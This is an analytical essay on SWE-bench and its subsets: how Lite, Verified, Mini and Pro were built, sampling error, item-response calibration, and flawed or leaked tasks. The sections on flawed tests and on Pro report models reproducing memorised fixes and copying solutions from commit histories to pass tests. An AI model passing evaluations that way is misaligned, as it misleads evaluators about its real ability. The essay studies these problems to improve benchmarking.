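Most evaluators of coding agents run a fixed subset of SWE-bench, either Lite or Verified, instead of the full set. Lite was designed to be cheaper and Verified to be fairer, but neither was designed to predict the score on the full set. The two agents with comparable results score about twice as high on Verified as on the full set. The subsets may preserve rankings better than scores, but the published results cover too few agents to tell.

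### How each set came about

The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task pairs a GitHub issue with the code change that resolved it. The agent gets the issue and the repository but not the tests. Its patch passes if it makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking tests that succeeded before. With a limit of $4 per task, running SWE-agent on the full set could cost more than $8,000, according to *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*.

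The maintainers of SWE-bench released Lite in March 2024 for people who can't afford to run the full benchmark. They removed tasks with images, outside links or fewer than 40 words of description, and tasks whose tests check error messages. They also removed tasks whose reference solution edits more than one file, makes more than three separate edits, or creates or deletes a file. Lite is a sample of 300 of the remaining tasks, from 11 of the 12 repositories. The maintainers say it preserves the full set's range of difficulty, but OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as easier. Lite probably is easier, because the rules remove tasks that need larger changes.

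OpenAI built Verified with SWE-bench's maintainers because many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 random tasks from the full set. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. It then selected 500 of these, keeping as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

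The screening removed a larger share of long tasks than of shorter ones. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, were expected to take more than an hour, but Verified contains only 45 such tasks. The screening kept about 12% of the long tasks, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones.

HAL uses a 50-task subset of Verified called Mini, which is probably not random, although Kapoor and colleagues describe it that way. According to *SWE-Replay* (2026), Mini has about the same distribution of difficulty and performance as Verified but needs 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB. A random tenth of the tasks should need 13 GB or more on average, so someone probably chose the tasks partly for their small environments. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) also uses 50 Verified tasks, but they come from only two of the 12 repositories, with 25 from Django and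 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. A score on "50 Verified tasks" therefore means little without the list of tasks.

SWE-bench Pro is a separate, harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. They require longer changes and come from a wider range of repositories and programming languages.

### Raw scores

Few agents have published scores on two of these sets with the same scaffold. The table lists two that do, followed by two models whose Verified and Mini scores come from different scaffolds.

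| Model | Scaffold | Date | Full set | Verified | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-agent | March–April 2024 | 12.5% | 22.4% | |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | August 2024 | 16% | 33.2% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent on Verified, SWE-agent on Mini | September 2025 (model release) | | 70.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | mini-SWE-agent on Verified, SWE-agent on Mini | August 2025 (model release) | | 69.0% | 46% |

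GPT-4's scores come from the SWE-bench site and the leaderboard data in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, and GPT-4o's come from OpenAI. The Mini scores come from HAL's page *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. The Verified scores beside them come from *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the evaluation company Vals AI.

Scores are much higher on Verified than on the full set, and chance can't explain the gap. If Verified were a random 500 of the 2,294 tasks, GPT-4's score on it would have a standard error of 1.3 points, but the gap is ten points.

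A subset can produce higher scores because it has more easy tasks or fewer impossible ones. To find out which applied to Lite and Verified, OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a human was expected to need and compared pass rates within each group. These pass rates appeared to be the same on Lite as on the full set, so Lite is easier because of its mix of tasks. They were higher on Verified, most clearly for tasks of under an hour, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks of every length. An evaluator could therefore estimate a full-set score from a Lite score by reweighting the groups, but estimating it from a Verified score also requires knowing how the agent does on flawed tasks.

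No agent in the table has a Lite score. In August 2024 the best scores were 43% on Lite and 20% on the full set, but these may come from different agents. Scores depend too much on the scaffold to compare the two sets using different agents. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with CodeR.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about the same on Mini and Verified, but GPT-5 scores 23 points lower on Mini. A random sample of 50 of the 500 tasks would have a standard error of about six points, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Differences in scaffolds and settings probably account for much of it.

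Two scores on Verified may cover different tasks. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own infrastructure. An agent that passes 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80%, but on the 484 it could score anywhere from 79.3% to 82.6%, depending on how many of the 16 excluded tasks it passes.

### The order of agents

GPT-4o with Agentless beats GPT-4 with SWE-agent on both the full set and Verified, but one pair is far too little evidence that Verified preserves rankings. More pairs are hard to find by matching leaderboard entries because submitters don't have to document their systems in detail, as Martinez and Franch (2025) point out in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, a study of submissions to Lite and Verified.

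A better comparison needs no new runs, because Lite and Verified are subsets of the full set, and any agent that has run the full set has already run every task in both. SWE-bench keeps all official submissions in one repository, and Duan and colleagues found 14 agents with complete, readable traces for the full set. They didn't test whether one set predicts another, but anyone with these records could rank the 14 agents on Lite, on Verified and on the remaining tasks.

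That would still be a weak test, because a rank correlation of 0.9 among 14 agents would have a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.97.

Results on Verified suggest that the mix of tasks can affect how agents rank. Vals AI lists 88 agents, nearly all using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both pass 79.6% of the tasks. But on the 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours, Sonnet 5 passes 76% and Gemini passes 50%, while Gemini does slightly better on the shorter ones. If 22% of the tasks took more than an hour, as in the full SWE-bench, the same pass rates would give Sonnet 5 a score of 79.0% and Gemini 75.1%. This pair is an unusually clear example, and 42 tasks is a small sample, so the gap between most pairs would probably change less.

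### Ability on a common scale

An agent's estimated ability, θ, could carry over between task sets even when its score doesn't, because item response theory corrects for task difficulty. To check this, an evaluator would calibrate every task on the full set, then estimate each agent's θ once from the Verified tasks and once from the others. If ability estimates do carry over, the two should differ only by chance.

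A rough version of this check is possible for the two agents with scores on both the full set and Verified. GPT-4 passed 286 tasks on the full set (12.47%) and 112 on Verified (22.4%), so it passed 174 of the other 1,794 tasks, or 9.7%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 11.2%.

| Tasks | GPT-4 with SWE-agent | GPT-4o with Agentless | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 in Verified | 22.4% | 33.2% | 0.54 |
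| The other 1,794 | 9.7% | 11.2% | 0.16 |

The gap in log-odds is much smaller on the other tasks than on the Verified tasks. If the other tasks were only harder, the two gaps should be about the same, so those tasks seem to separate agents less well, as flawed tasks would. This evidence is weak because the calculation assumes that each agent got the same results on the Verified tasks in both evaluations, but OpenAI did a single new run of Agentless after helping to build a new harness for SWE-bench.

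Verified and Pro are harder to put on one scale because Pro isn't a subset of SWE-bench. Ge and colleagues link the two through language models that appear on both leaderboards, since complete agents rarely do. In their data, every model on Pro used the same scaffold. If that scaffold appears only on Pro, adding 1 to its ability and 1 to the difficulty of every Pro task leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the results can show which models are better on Pro but not how hard its tasks are compared with Verified's. If the scaffold also appears on Verified, the link depends on the scaffold helping equally on both benchmarks.

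### Sampling error at each size

A subset's size limits what it can show, however good its tasks are. The table applies to agents that pass 70% of tasks and run each task once, when the aim is to estimate performance on all tasks of the same kind.

| Tasks | Standard error | Gap needed to tell two agents apart at 95%, unpaired | Same, paired, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (Mini) | 6.5 points | 18.0 points | 12.7 points |
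| 300 (Lite) | 2.6 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 500 (Verified) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 2,294 (full set) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The last column is for two agents that ran the same tasks and whose results have a correlation of 0.5 across them.

On Vals AI's leaderboard, 40 of the 88 agents score between 70% and 80%. Even if two agents ran the same tasks and their results had a correlation of 0.5, Mini couldn't reliably separate any two of these 40, and Verified could separate only those about four or more points apart.

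Mini's scores can also vary a lot between repeated evaluations. HAL's page shows two evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-agent, at 54% and 68%, a difference of seven tasks. The first cost about $1,790 and the second about $913, so chance may not be the only reason their scores differ. Two evaluations of Claude Haiku 4.5 both scored 24%.

### Subsets that count towards the full score

A subset's scores correlate with those of the benchmark that contains it partly because the same results count towards both. If all agents were equally able and their results differed only by luck, their scores on k tasks would still have a correlation of √(k/N) with their scores on all N. This correlation would be 0.36 for Lite and 0.47 for Verified within the full set, and 0.65 for Ndzomga's mid-range subset, which keeps 21 of Mini's 50 tasks.

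How much this inflates a real correlation depends on how much the agents differ. The table below is for 50 tasks drawn at random from 500, with luck and task-specific strengths adding a variance of 0.15 to each result.

| Standard deviation of agents' true scores | Correlation with the other 450 tasks | Correlation with all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 2 points | 0.25 | 0.45 |
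| 5 points | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 15 points | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The inflation hardly matters on a leaderboard where agents' scores vary widely, but among agents with similar scores it can nearly double the correlation and make a poor subset look moderately useful.

Comparing the subset only with the tasks outside it, as in the middle column, corrects for the overlap. The overlap does no harm when the only aim is to predict the final score on one particular leaderboard, since the subset's results count towards that score. But a comparison that includes the overlap is misleading as evidence that the subset would rank agents the way new tasks would.

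### Flawed tests and memorized solutions

All these calculations assume that a pass means a correct solution and a failure means a wrong one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that this is often untrue of Verified. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). Even if the other 362 tasks have none, that is 16% of Verified, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

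In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix fails if its author chose another name. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for extra functionality, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covers only one. The remaining seven have other faults.

Such defects distort the task parameters. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, but its tests reject four out of five correct fixes at random. Its pass rate cannot exceed 20%, and the most information it can give drops from 0.25 to 0.03. An evaluator who fits the two-parameter model, which has no ceiling below 100%, would mistake the unfair task for an extremely hard one, with an estimated difficulty above 4 and a discrimination of roughly 0.5.

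Memorized solutions distort the parameters in another way. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that model developers often use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from Django's later release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the description didn't ask for it.

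An adaptive test can give high priority to a task that is both flawed and memorized. Suppose 24 reference agents have abilities spread evenly from −2 to 2, and the six strongest are also the newest and have seen the fix. Those six pass and the other 18 fail. The two-parameter model would put the difficulty near 1 and the discrimination very high, because the results separate strong agents from weak ones perfectly. The test would then select this task early for any agent with an ability near 1. A strong new agent that hadn't seen the fix would fail the task, and the test would underestimate its ability.

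The latest scores suggest that memorization, or something like it, is common. On Vals AI's leaderboard, 17 of the 88 agents score above 83.6% on Verified, which would be the highest possible score if the 82 flawed tasks were impossible. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Newer agents may remember the fixes or be better at guessing what the tests require, and some of the defects may be less serious than the audit concluded, but the scores alone don't show which of these explains the results.

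OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, then audited it in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

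Some of Pro's defects raise scores. The engineers named weak test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete fixes pass, which raises the floor of the item's curve and makes the task look too easy. An evaluator therefore can't correct Pro scores by adding a fixed number of points for broken tasks.

### Little information near the ceiling

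Even if every test were sound, Verified would now provide little information about the best agents. With a discrimination of 1, one result gives 0.25 units of information when the agent has a 50% chance of passing, 0.05 when the chance is 95%, and 0.03 when it is 97%. Claude Opus 5 passes 97% of the tasks, so all 500 together give at most 14.6 units, about as much as 58 tasks that it had a 50% chance of passing. At the $1.29 per task that Vals AI reports, running all 500 tasks costs $645, while 58 such tasks at the same price would cost $75.

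The top seven agents on that leaderboard score between 95.0% and 97.0%. At that level, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 2.4 points to distinguish two agents, so their order could easily be luck. It may also depend on which flawed tests each agent happens to pass.

Verified is more informative about weaker agents. The median agent on the leaderboard scores 75%, where a result gives about 0.19 units. For agents at that level, the longer tasks are the most useful:

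| Expected human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 passes | Information per task | Claude Opus 5 passes | Information per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 90% | 0.09 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 0.19 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 43% | 0.25 | 90% | 0.09 |

These figures are upper limits because they treat all the tasks in a group as equally hard. They still show why selecting tasks can't fix Verified's lack of information about the strongest agents. Running Opus 5 on only the 42 tasks in the last row would give at most as much information as running it on about 15 tasks it had an even chance of solving. Agents should reach Lite's ceiling even sooner, because its rules exclude larger changes.

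### Current standing

The SWE-bench site still lists the full set, Lite and Verified. Its default view of Verified runs every model in the same mini-SWE-agent scaffold, which makes results easier to compare but doesn't fix flaws in the tasks. The site still recommends Lite to people with little computing power, although OpenAI said in 2024 that Verified superseded both Lite and the full set.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models because scores have reached the ceiling. The newest model on HAL's page for Mini dates from October 2025.

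OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of Pro, on which the best public score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. An evaluator who still wants to use Verified or Pro can remove the tasks that the audits flagged, but then has to recompute every older agent's score on the remaining tasks.

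## How much calibration is needed and how long it stays valid

A short test of a new agent relies on results from earlier agents that ran the whole benchmark. Those full runs cost money, and the task parameters estimated from them go out of date. The evaluator's savings therefore depend on how many agents they can test before recalibrating.

### When calibration pays for itself

If calibration costs K and each later agent costs s less to test, the method pays for itself after K/s later agents.

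A full evaluation on the 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified on HAL costs a median of $163, and Ndzomga estimates that the mid-range rule saves $94.50 per agent. If an evaluator runs 15 reference agents at the median price only for calibration, and every later agent saves $94.50, calibration costs $2,445 and the savings cover it after 26 later agents. With five reference agents, calibration would cost $815 and the savings would cover it after nine.

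If all agents cost the same to run, the break-even point doesn't depend on token prices. It is the number of reference agents divided by the share of the cost saved, which for the mid-range rule is 15/0.58, or about 26 agents. A method that saved 90% would break even after 17. If later agents cost ten times as much as the reference agents, the mid-range rule would break even after three. But cheap reference agents are often weak, which makes calibration less reliable for strong agents.

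A leaderboard that would have run its first 15 agents on every task anyway has no extra calibration cost to recover, so it starts saving money with the sixteenth. Other evaluators can avoid that cost too by calibrating on published results. Ndzomga therefore asks benchmark operators to publish one file with a row for each agent-task pair, giving the outcome, scaffold, model and date.

An evaluator could also save money without calibration by running a random subset of tasks and counting the passes. Johnson and Helm, in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, predicted SWE-bench Verified scores to within 3.4 points on average from 20 adaptively chosen tasks. Counting passes would take roughly 100 random tasks to match that accuracy. At Johnson and Helm's assumed price of $2 a run, calibration saves about $160 per new agent. Running their 107 reference agents on 100 tasks each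 would cost $21,400, which would take about 134 new agents to recover. They avoided this cost by using public records.

### How many reference agents are enough

Ndzomga recommends five to ten reference agents for a first estimate of each task's pass rate and about 15 for stable results. The table shows how the extra agents change the calculated chance that the mid-range rule keeps a task, assuming the reference agents are a random sample of all agents.

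| Reference agents | Task that 50% of all agents pass | Task that 10% of all agents pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 8% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% |
| 15 | 88% | 1% |
| 30 | 98% | under 1% |

With five agents, the rule wrongly drops more than a third of the ideal tasks. Using 15 agents instead of 10 mainly helps exclude very hard tasks, which harmed rankings the most in Ndzomga's tests.

Johnson and Helm found that when new agents ran five random SWE-bench tasks, blending item response theory with traces gave an average error of 8.1 points with 20 reference agents and 6.3 with 107. With 107 reference agents, a single task was enough to reach 8.1 points, so at that accuracy the 87 additional reference agents save four runs, or $8, per new agent. Running those 87 on 100 tasks each would cost $17,400, which would take 2,175 new agents to recover. Extra reference agents are useful when their results are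 free, but on these figures there is little reason to pay for them.

Estimating discrimination takes more agents than estimating difficulty. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared the one-, two- and three-parameter models on single-turn questions, using results from 172 language models. The extra parameters didn't improve predictions, probably because even 172 models were too few to estimate them well.

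Estimating difficulty may require far fewer models. In *RIDE* (2025), adding two weaker models to a group of 35 hardly changed the difficulty ranking of 2,000 single-turn maths questions (τ = 0.997). This is weak evidence of stability, because the same 35 models contributed to both rankings.

### Predicting difficulty without running agents

Truong and colleagues also estimate the difficulty of questions that no language model has answered. They convert each question's text into a vector and train a model to predict difficulty from it, using questions with known results. Adding a question to the test then takes one prediction instead of answers from many language models.

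Ge and colleagues adapt this method to coding agents. The text of a coding task may not reveal how much code has to change or what the tests check, so they also use the repository, the tests and the reference solution. They describe each task with a vector from a language model, a language model's ratings on 15 features, or both. The features include how easy a solution is to verify and how much specialist knowledge the task requires. They fit the Rasch model to existing results to estimate each task's difficulty, then use ridge regression to predict the difficulties from these descriptions.

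The table shows how well the predicted difficulties separate passes from failures, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For new tasks, the baseline uses only each agent's average success rate. For an unseen benchmark, it uses the language model's average and ignores the scaffold. The oracle again uses all the results. GSO is a benchmark where agents make software run faster.

| What the method predicts | Baseline | Best result from task content | Oracle |
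|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Unseen benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

Predicting task difficulty from task content closes about half of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, but less than 40% on an unseen benchmark. Ge and colleagues regard the difficulties predicted for the unseen benchmark as a coarse first estimate.

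The additional material helped more on some benchmarks than on others. In a separate comparison using only the language model's ratings, the issue text alone gave an AUC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, and adding the repository, tests and solution raised it to 0.845. The gain was similar on GSO (from 0.710 to 0.774) but smaller on Terminal-Bench (from 0.789 to 0.799).

Because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, it would not change if every predicted difficulty on a new benchmark were one unit too low. Scores predicted from the agents' known abilities, however, would be too high. Running a few agents on the benchmark would reveal this kind of error. Errors that vary randomly between tasks do less harm because they partly cancel. With 25 tasks that an agent has an even chance of solving, a typical error of one unit in each difficulty raises the standard error of the ability estimate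 from 0.40 to about 0.45.

### How a calibration ages

Agents can become too good for the tasks. The estimated difficulties may still be correct, but the results become predictable. Suppose a subset has 21 tasks, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The standard error of an agent's estimated ability θ is 0.44 at θ = 0, 0.67 at θ = 2 and 1.03 at θ = 3. Recalibrating the same tasks wouldn't help, because the evaluator needs harder ones.

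When a task leaks into training data, it becomes easier only for agents whose models were trained on it. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of 20 tasks, but its model has memorised the solutions to five of them and now passes those 95% of the time. It will pass about 12 tasks instead of ten, and its estimated ability will be 0.46 too high. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) identifies saturation and leaked data as reasons benchmarks lose their power to separate models. SWE-bench Verified now has both problems.

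The best evidence on how quickly agent benchmarks age comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0. It had 50 agents at launch in October 2025 and gained 51 more over the next 105 days, with 17 types of scaffold that were absent at launch. Ndzomga reports that task selection got worse over this period but doesn't say by how much.

Ndzomga's test over time doesn't show how long a frozen subset lasts, because Ndzomga chose the tasks again before each new submission, using all the results so far. It does show that a regularly updated subset works well. The mid-range rule had a ρ of 0.975 in that test, against 0.986 when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time.

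### Agents stronger than every reference agent

Calibration is least reliable for agents that are stronger than all the reference agents, as the most interesting new agents often are. The leaderboard entries that Johnson and Helm used as SWE-bench reference agents score at most 79.2%, while Claude Opus 5 now passes 97% of the Verified tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard.

Past results give little information about how difficult very hard tasks are. Suppose 24 reference agents with ability 0 all fail a task. With 95% confidence, their chance of passing it is below 12%, so its difficulty is above about 2. But the difficulty could be 2 or 6, and a new agent with ability 4 would pass the task 88% of the time if it is 2 and 12% of the time if it is 6.

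The prior causes a further error. Johnson and Helm assume that each new agent's ability comes from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the reference agents' abilities. This improves estimates for ordinary agents but pulls the estimate for an exceptional one towards the average. Suppose the reference abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a new agent runs 20 tasks with difficulty 1. If it passes 18, the ability that best fits the results alone is 3.2, but with the prior the most probable value is 2.3. If it passes all 20, the most probable value is 2.8, however strong the agent is. A wider prior would reduce the pull but leave the estimate very uncertain, because the test has no tasks that the agent is likely to fail.

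Johnson and Helm also convert ability to a full-benchmark score with a curve fitted to the reference agents, so they have to extrapolate for an agent stronger than all of these. None of their tests is designed to measure the error in that case. Until someone measures it, the safest course is to run such an agent on the whole benchmark, which also provides the data needed to recalibrate the hard tasks.

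### Checking whether the calibration still works

Ndzomga recommends keeping the subset fixed, running some agents on the full benchmark to check it, and choosing new tasks only if ρ falls below 0.75. An evaluator who also predicts scores should refit the regression after every five to ten new agents.

The check on ρ needs many full runs to be informative. With ten full runs, an observed ρ of 0.90 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.98, so it can't rule out a true value below the threshold. An evaluator who runs every tenth agent in full needs 100 agents to collect ten such results and gives up a tenth of the savings, which moves the break-even point in the earlier example from 26 agents to 29.

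Misfit checks can find problems sooner, because they use results from individual tasks. For each task, the evaluator compares the number of new agents that passed with the number the model predicted:

z = (passes − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

Here p is each agent's predicted chance of passing, and the sums cover all the new agents that ran the task. If ten agents each had a 50% chance and nine passed, z is 2.5. The task may have leaked, or a new tool may have made it easier, but about four in 200 such tasks would give a result at least this extreme by chance. The evaluator should therefore read the traces before removing the task.

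Li and colleagues calibrated ATLAS on single-turn questions and found that their item response model had an acceptable or good fit on every benchmark. They note that earlier work, including *tinyBenchmarks*, didn't report checks of model fit. A good fit at calibration doesn't guarantee a good fit for later agents, so evaluators need to repeat the check.

Misfit checks can miss some changes in the tasks. An adaptive test rarely gives an agent tasks that look too easy or too hard for it, so changes in those tasks can go unnoticed. Adding a few randomly chosen tasks to each test would help. The checks also miss a change that makes every task easier by the same amount, because the ability estimates rise instead and the residuals look normal. Comparing the results with those on new, private tasks could reveal this.

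### Writing new tasks where information is short

When the existing tasks no longer provide enough information, someone has to write new ones. Truong and colleagues train a language model to write single-turn questions of a requested difficulty, rewarding it more the closer a question's predicted difficulty is to the target. The model could learn to exploit errors in the difficulty predictor, so the questions still need testing on real models.

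Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, write new tasks for coding agents. Each task is a software repository with several planted security flaws. The agent has to find and fix them without breaking the software, and hidden tests check both. To decide how difficult the next tasks should be, SecProbe calculates an information gap at each level of ability:

G(θ) = (share of agents near θ) / (ε + information from existing tasks at θ)

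The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If 40% of agents are near θ = 1, where existing tasks give 10 units of information, the gap there is 0.04. If another 10% are near θ = −1, where the tasks give only 2 units, the gap there is larger, at 0.05, so SecProbe would look for tasks with a difficulty of −1. If it has no suitable task, a group of language-model agents writes one, and an automatic check rejects it unless the reference solution gets full marks and the flawed version doesn't.

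Luo and colleagues started with 150 tasks and aimed to reduce the largest gap to 30% of its initial size. SecProbe needed 94 more tasks, compared with 178 when tasks were generated at random and 196 when they were all generated from one initial plan. This comparison favours SecProbe because its rule is designed to reduce that gap.

Luo and colleagues ran a more independent test, using held-out agents. They wrote and calibrated 353 tasks using six language models, then tested three other models with two scaffolds each. An adaptive test needed 140 tasks to reduce the typical error in ability to 0.15, compared with 181 for random selection and 194 for a fixed list ordered by expected information. None of the four replay studies compared earlier included a fixed list chosen by the same information rule, so this result is useful evidence for adapting, though it comes from only three models.

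Writing a SecProbe task costs about $0.64, much less than calibrating it. Luo and colleagues budget about $5,000 to run 18 agents once on all 353 tasks, or $14 a task. They can control difficulty only roughly. In 30 sets of easy, medium and hard versions of the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44% of its runs on the easy versions, 27% on the medium and 13% on the hard, but only 73% of the sets were in the intended order. The difficulty of a new task therefore remains uncertain until agents have run it.

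Adding new tasks also changes what the full-benchmark score means. A leaderboard can keep old and new agents comparable if some agents run both the old and the new tasks, which puts all the difficulties on one scale. It can then report each agent's ability on that scale, or keep reporting a score on the original tasks while they remain informative.
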